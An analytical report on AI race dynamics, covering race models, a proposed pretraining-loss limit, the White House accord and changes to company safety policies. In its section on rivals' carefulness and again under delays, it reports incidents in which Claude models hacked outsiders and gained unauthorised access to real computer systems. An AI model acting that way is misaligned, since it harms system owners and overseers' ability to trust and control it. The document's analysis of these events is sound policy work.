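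Companies gain less from moving fast when their findings spill over to competitors. Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish only some of their findings, and publish them late. Those findings also reach companies abroad that the rule may not cover.

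### When rivals can see and respond

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at speed *g*, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race.

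- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but a permanent race cannot.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both firms would get by racing together. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival never does. In the paper's example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With λ at 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing. But if the leader slows for a while and its rival keeps racing, the leader gets about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. Even a penalty this small can keep the race going, and no firm can end it alone.

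Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead, because it must wait for the follower to catch up before the two continue together. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide their best models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if they reveal their capabilities soon enough, which is a practical problem when companies keep models internal for months.

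This seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that learns the race is close can respond only by cutting safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know that a rival will see them speed up and may respond, which deters cheating. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), considers trust as well as transparency. It finds that two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever when each is confident that the other is rational.

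Fear of catastrophe does not always stop a race. In the two-company example, suppose that each company also loses twice the value of the prize if there is a catastrophe. The threshold for *s* rises from 0.5625 to 0.8125, so the extra fear helps. But if *s* is 0.9, both companies still go fast, and each expects to lose 0.25, although each would expect to gain 0.25 if both went slowly.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer any disaster its rivals caused, so it may as well try to win. Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race riskier. The University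 of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) points out that this could explain why executives call for regulation while they invest billions in going faster, since a rule that binds everyone would let each firm slow down without falling behind its rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument further with a model in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision, leaving only the fear that the other side will build the AI first. This would make sense if the danger were the same whoever built it and however fast they went. In the two-company example, a company lowers the risk by slowing down, so the danger still affects its decision.

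The models also differ on whether one firm's restraint leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is large compared with what everyone keeps, and they speed up if the prize is smaller. Gan's inputs fall exactly on the boundary between these two cases, where a small cut by one company has no effect on the others.

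### A limit on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is its average error,

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Perplexity, which Pachocki also uses, is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

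OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more transformative abilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that companies promise not to go below an agreed loss until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his example of a milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

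The proposal limits capability directly, so a company couldn't get around it just by using the same chips more efficiently. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss a better basis for pacing than compute, though not necessarily the right one.

But loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, companies reward a model for successful answers, which can improve it greatly without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The figures come from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the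 frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. He warned that companies held back in pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Checking is difficult because each company measures loss on its own private code and divides text into tokens differently. If one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its loss for that word is 2.77. A model that splits the word into two tokens can predict the whole word equally well but average a loss of 1.39 per token. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, so Davidmanheim notes that comparing loss per token would make them look closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's, and the limit would favour OpenAI. An outside evaluator could avoid both problems by testing every model on the same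 secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

A company could still cheat on a limit on pre-training loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that someone could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high enough to seem safe. They think a limit on loss would be good but weaker than other pacing proposals, and would use it alongside other measures. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI had not proposed.

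### The essays by Amodei and Altman

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, he wrote that progress would "still seem fast". His November follow-up set out principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. A law could give inspectors access to a company's records and set penalties for breaking the rules. Until there is one, outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's account of its steps.

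In July, Altman said that OpenAI "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, Axios reported. In October he went over three proposals the industry had discussed with his staff, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting every developer to agree on one would be hard. On 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay that described OpenAI's pause in September as having "a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief notes that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, so rivals would have to take OpenAI's word for future restraint too.

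Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Whether a slowdown would help Anthropic depends on the form it takes. Suppose a follower is three months behind, and a rule halves everyone's research speed. By the lag formula for two isolated companies, the follower now needs six months to reach the leader's current level, so the capability gap stays the same but the leader's lead in time doubles. Under a fixed capability ceiling, the leader stops when it reaches the ceiling, and the follower catches up if the ceiling stays in place long enough. A company that believes leads compound should therefore much prefer a speed limit when it is ahead and a ceiling when it is behind.

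Smaller companies might lose under either kind of rule if they had to pay for audits and wait for permission. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. Amodei's position at the front of the race is a good reason to examine his plan closely, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Many of the staff who signed the July petition worked for companies that would have had to give up a lead or a chance to catch up.

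### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is the agreement with the most prominent signatories. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. Each company promised to set up internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, a team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results.

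The accord does not limit compute, research spending, capability or anything else that determines speed. It is voluntary and sets no penalties, though according to its text Congress might later turn the steps into law. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that it was "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

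Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the accord does not require the company to publish the audit results. The terms keep the companies in the same order. They probably suit large companies best, since large companies can most easily pay for several layers of oversight. Nvidia also loses nothing, because it can keep selling chips to everyone. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns, according to a law firm that Gan cites.

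Gan applied the race model to the accord and concluded that the accord would not slow anyone down. If audits led every company to put 25 percent of its compute into safety, five times the assumed level, the racing companies would raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 54 percent. This result assumes that the companies would take the extra compute from customers, but Gan's model ignores the revenue they would lose by doing so. The accord could still make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors would already be working inside the companies and would need only a new rule to check.

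### The case against slowing

Delaying AI means more people will die if it turns out to be as useful as its makers hope. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Gan's common rule takes more than four years longer than the race, and the calculation counts only the companies' own gains, discounted by about 3 percent a year, and leaves out patients.

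By a rough calculation from Gan's equations, if each month of delay lost 0.75 percent of AI's total value, about 9 percent a year, the best common rule would take 55 months and accept a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. At 2.75 percent a month, or 28 percent a year, the best rule would accept a 33 percent risk. A person who puts great weight on lost benefits should therefore want to go much faster than Gan's common rule, but still more slowly than the race. Someone who thinks the danger is small could reasonably prefer not to slow down at all.

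The most common political objection concerns China. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". Leavy (2026) makes a similar case against Amodei in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei partly shares the worry, writing that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

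Bessent assumes that a Chinese lead would be decisive. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and skilled engineers also matter. If leads don't compound, the United States could lose first place and later regain it, as several companies have.

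The American lead leaves some room to slow down, even for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be disastrous. Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and 2025. If American companies halved their speed and Chinese companies kept up the old American pace, the Chinese would catch up after 14 months. If half of Chinese progress depended on American advances and slowed along with them, catching up would take 28 months. Both figures assume that the average lag still holds and that no better Chinese model is being kept secret.

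A joint limit would use up less of the lead, but China would have to accept it. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), freelance policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in Cold War arms talks. No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and Americans could not check whether a Chinese company was keeping to a loss limit if each company scored itself on its own private code.

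## Safety decisions at companies that think they must lead

Staff at a cautious AI company can fear the race and still want to win it. They expect someone to build very powerful AI whatever their company does. They argue that a careful company should stay ahead because the leader has the most influence over the others and has time to pause and work on safety, which a less careful leader would not do.

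Amodei calls Anthropic's version the "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the bar for the whole industry by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He restated this in an October 2026 reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), writing that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them ...". *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, an outsider's account, describes the aim as "a seat at the table". After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin objected to the remark, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

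### Whether a careful company has to be first

The claim that someone else will build powerful AI is now well supported. Several companies work at the frontier and others follow within months, so Anthropic could not prevent the technology by shutting down, though it could still affect when it arrives. A careful company that keeps setting records makes its rivals hurry and gives them better outputs to copy, so its participation may bring dangerous systems sooner.

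There is also good evidence that a frontier company can set standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union also built on these frameworks.

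But Anthropic published that policy, its most widely copied standard, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best public model, and GPT-4 stayed ahead for another five months. Governments and rivals might have ignored a company with poor models, so this is a reason to stay near the frontier, but it does little to support the claim that safety work requires being first.

It is harder to check whether rivals would be less careful, because outsiders see little of what any company does with its unreleased models. Anthropic's record is mixed. Among other complaints, Calvin objected to the company's letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in the letter, which it later walked back. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, criticised both.

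The premises depend on each other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent if the careful company leads and 25 percent if a rival does. If racing raises the careful company's chance of leading from 20 to 50 percent, it lowers the overall risk from 23 to 20 percent. But if racing also makes every company move faster, and this adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk, the overall risk rises. Now suppose the rival is nearly as careful, with a risk of 18 percent. Racing then lowers the overall risk by only 0.9 points, and a slight acceleration would cancel that.

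If early leads compound, whoever gets ahead stays ahead, so even a small improvement in the careful company's chances of leading is worth a lot. If leads fade, the careful company will sometimes be behind anyway, as Anthropic was in 2023, and it needs ways to be useful when it is.

### Zarkesh's letter to Anthropic's staff

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh resigned around the end of August 2026, partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better, and then had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, in AI safety and in the media. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic's staff and leaders as sincere altruists. Zarkesh thinks the trouble starts with this altruism, because someone who expects Anthropic to do more good than its competitors has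 a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that protect its lead.

Zarkesh sees the effect in how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to regard progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

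The belief also gives companies an incentive to distrust their rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it does not trust others to lead, so trusting OpenAI more would weaken its case for moving fast. In the example above, raising the estimate of the rival's risk from 18 to 25 percent more than triples the benefit of racing. Staff who want to believe their work is good therefore have a motive to choose the higher figure. Zarkesh reports having felt this personally and recognised its full extent only after leaving.

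In the letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for bringing in outside evaluators, delaying its next frontier pretraining run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. Zarkesh also praises its alignment research and its work with politicians on regulation. But Zarkesh says Anthropic has done harm by speeding up the race, helping Chinese companies through distillation, and taking a hawkish view of competitors and China that has hampered cooperation.

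When OpenAI published its models' pretraining losses with no assurance that rivals would do the same, Zarkesh called this an olive branch and feared that Anthropic would find it hard to return such trust. Eight days after the letter appeared, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which counts somewhat against that worry. But Kaplan also argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Zarkesh had predicted that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any pacing mechanism, and that even Anthropic might be unable to separate them from its commercial interests. Zarkesh suspects the same problem at OpenAI, which may favour a loss limit because the limit would suit it.

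Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, discusses this responsibility in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing as So8res (2026). He says he has no confident answer on whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

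### How much lead there is to spend

A company that plans to pause late in AI development to work on safety needs a lead long enough for the pause to be useful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long essay on the forum LessWrong, infers such a plan from Anthropic's behaviour. According to the essay, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. It would then finish the intelligence explosion and attempt a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the danger from everyone else. Anthropic has not published a plan in these terms.

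CA23 argues that Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed but lists six points in its favour. Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few people have laid out a complete plan for it. The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. People today are not especially moral, which could justify Anthropic gaining power. Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's. Commercial success brings influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

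The spread of the RSP supports the point about competitors. The point about negligible misalignment doesn't fit the strategy well, because a company that thought the risk was negligible would have little reason to stop and use its lead to work on alignment.

CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month when the time comes. The public record gives little reason to expect much more. The median lead since 2023 has been about seven weeks, and in late November 2026 the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level. Either company could have a longer lead with its unreleased models.

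In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the general idea of using up a lead. He prefers a long global pause and calls the alternative dangerous. But if nobody can arrange a global pause, he thinks the leading safety-minded companies should stop at the last possible moment and use very advanced AI systems to study alignment. SURA is his name for the opposing view that such companies must "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" even if the race goes on without them. He objects that its supporters would give up the backup plan for at most a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause.

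If advanced AI sped up safety research tenfold, researchers could do ten months of work in one. But some steps, such as large training runs and human checks of the results, would not speed up as much. If researchers found in the third week that they had to retrain the model from scratch, a month would probably be too short.

Alexander's version also allows several companies to stop together and use their joint lead over the next competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google might have three months before the best open-weight model caught up, based on Raschka's estimate, whereas Anthropic alone would have a few weeks. Agreeing with rivals may let a careful company gain time while giving up the least, but the distrust that Zarkesh describes makes agreement harder.

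Anyone who believes that early leads compound will find it hard to stop on schedule. Near the end of the race, each extra week of lead seems more valuable than ever, and there is always a case for stopping slightly later. Alexander accepts that his plan depends on making sure that companies use up their lead when the time comes.

### Dropping the promise to pause

A useful test of whether competition caused a decision is whether the company would have made it without rivals. A monopolist would still drop an unworkable rule and respond to new knowledge.

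Anthropic made its best-known change on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The table follows Williams and Freund's comparison. RAND Security Level 4 is a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
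|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic starts with strict safeguards and may loosen them if rivals lack equivalent ones | Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| RAND Security Level 4 | Anthropic's own future requirement | Recommendation for the whole industry |
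| AI that does AI research | Anthropic must argue that risks are acceptable once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | The threshold is a model that fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and the argument is an industry recommendation |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

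Anthropic named competition as its main reason. It argued that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This reason applies only if the company has rivals.

Anthropic's other reason would partly apply even without competitors. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A monopolist would have the same incentive, though a weaker one, because it would lose no ground during a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also claims that the very highest security standards are not currently possible. The old policy covered that case by requiring a pause when nobody could yet build the necessary safeguards.

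In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he was "affirmatively excited" about the change to the policy because the old version had perverse effects that were likely to grow. He does not think either version, as a voluntary policy, could keep risks low.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people believed. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, a footnote allowed it to do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that Anthropic employees had never described the commitments in conversation as depending on what other companies did.

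Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a loss, because a company that broke a clear promise would face public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and one that kept it would give governments a credible warning. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company carries on would have less effect.

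Critics also argue that if only common rules can solve the problem, as Anthropic says, the company should push harder for them. Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic had played a key part in California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Calvin objects to a later draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

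In Version 3.0, Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead. This condition could eventually show how much competition mattered. If Anthropic gains a lead of several months and doesn't adopt them, fear of falling behind was probably not what held it back. But a company that thinks every lead is fragile may never call its own lead clear, so the test would work better if Anthropic said in advance how many months would count.

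### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Some businesses use AI under zero data retention, meaning the supplier does not store their requests or the model's answers. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended this for the company's most capable models. Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days on every platform, but it changed this policy on 1 September.

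Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains both decisions. A skilled attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks alarming. Anthropic wrote that checking each exchange separately and then discarding it is therefore "not sufficient". But many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data to be stored. After consulting more than 100 customers, the company designed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's staff.

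Zarkesh cites this as a safety policy that gave way to competition, but the full terms are less of a retreat than that suggests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default was still 30 days in November, and only eligible customers could avoid it, for a limited time and only for their own internal business applications. Automatic checks still applied to each request. The new system may also protect customers well against outside attackers, although if a company's own managers were misusing the model, the warnings would go to that same company.

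The temporary exemption is harder to defend. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no stored data until the new system was ready, and that system reached public beta only in late November, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Anthropic therefore allowed a form of monitoring it had called insufficient for nearly three months. The company had named theft of business customers' credentials as one of the dangers, which applies even though large, well-known businesses may be unlikely attackers themselves.

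OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic may have been matching a rival, or both companies may have heard the same complaints from the same banks. A monopolist would also have heard them, since a bank with strict confidentiality duties could have stayed with older models. But it would have had less reason to grant an exemption before the replacement was ready, because its customers could not have switched to a competitor. Competition therefore explains the exemption better than it explains the new system, which took months to roll out and presumably some time to design. Internal records of when work on the system began, and whether sales staff warned about lost customers, could settle the matter.

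### Rules that depend on rivals at other companies

OpenAI added a clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

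Such a clause has a sound justification apart from market share. If nine in ten would-be attackers could switch to the rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards would stop only a tenth of the attacks they used to. But the clause lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's rules. If two companies each promise to be slightly stricter than the worst competitor, both can lower their standards whenever that competitor does.

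Because OpenAI must announce any adjustment, the clause is unusually easy to check. An announcement would show which rival OpenAI had in mind and what it changed. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard only where attackers had an alternative, it would be plausible that it did so because the safeguard had become less useful. If it also lowered safeguards against dangers arising inside its own systems, which a rival's release doesn't affect, competitive pressure would be a more likely explanation.

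Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic did in its version 3.0. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In the same month, Meta published a framework with thresholds based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Under that wording, a model might cross a threshold if Meta released it first, but not if a rival had already released something equally dangerous.

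### Delays, pauses and outside evaluators

Companies that fear falling behind have also made decisions that slowed them down. Anthropic, for example, delayed pretraining and cited security as the reason. It had reported on 30 July that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and what it learned from them probably contributed to the delay.

How far such a delay sets Anthropic back depends partly on how it uses the chips in the meantime. Given what Anthropic pays for compute, it is unlikely to have left many of them idle. If it used them for reinforcement learning or to serve paying customers, a month's delay in pretraining would set its progress back by less than a month.

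Moving researchers to safety also slows a company's capabilities progress, and Greenblatt's formula from the discussion of compute gives a rough estimate of how much. If a company moves a tenth of its research labour away from capabilities and keeps the same compute for them, its pace falls to 0.9^0.55 ≈ 0.94 of what it was. An otherwise equal rival would gain about three weeks on it each year. With leads as short as seven weeks, a company that feared losing any ground would notice a three-week loss.

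In the spring of 2026, Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which it described as too dangerous for public release. About two months later it released Fable, a version with safeguards. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see such warnings as marketing. Withholding a model can also protect a lead, since rivals can't distil it and the company's own researchers can keep using it. A delay in training is therefore better evidence of restraint than a delay in release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

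OpenAI stopped training for a time after a security incident in July 2026, which Altman and Brockman later said hurt its competitive position. The company had other reasons to stop, since it needed to find out what had gone wrong and a second incident could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Still, it stopped without waiting for its rivals. By late November its best public model was level with Anthropic's, so the pause had not visibly weakened OpenAI's position. The full effect might appear only in later models, and outsiders would need the start and end dates of the affected training runs to measure it.

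Outside evaluators can check a company's claims more easily if they work inside it, with access to its staff and internal data. METR's work at Anthropic is the most detailed example. The arrangement takes up staff time and exposes secrets, but it may also have reassured investors shortly before the share sale. METR disagreed with Anthropic on some points, although Anthropic could redact the evidence. If Anthropic keeps inviting evaluators who criticise it, and lets them publish more, concern for its reputation will become a weaker explanation for why it invites them.

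Amodei thinks Anthropic's costly decisions far outweigh the ones that Calvin criticises. His list includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, its clash with the Pentagon, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a contribution of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The biological safeguards are also better evidence than the China policy that Anthropic puts safety ahead of its lead. Refusing Chinese customers loses revenue but hinders Chinese competitors, so a company that cared only about its lead might do the same. Strict biological safeguards hinder no rival, and they annoy legitimate researchers who could use another model.

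### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

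The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and responded that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. Competition could have made those rules stricter. METR's staff were working inside Anthropic at about the same time, and a company might worry that an evaluator with access to two rivals would pass ideas from one to the other, even by accident. This is speculation, and OpenAI has not given it as a reason.

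To judge OpenAI's explanation, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared and whether METR had a right to see it. An ordinary concern about trade secrets would explain much of how OpenAI treated them if they passed on details of training methods that METR did not need, but the company's explanation would be much harder to accept if they passed on evidence of dangerous behaviour. It would also help to know how the company treats employees who are equally careless about what they share with a supplier or an investor.

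The effect on other staff could matter even if OpenAI's account is correct. METR relied partly on interviews with staff at Anthropic. Researchers who think a mistake in dealing with an evaluator could end their careers will probably say less, and the evaluator may not learn what they left out.
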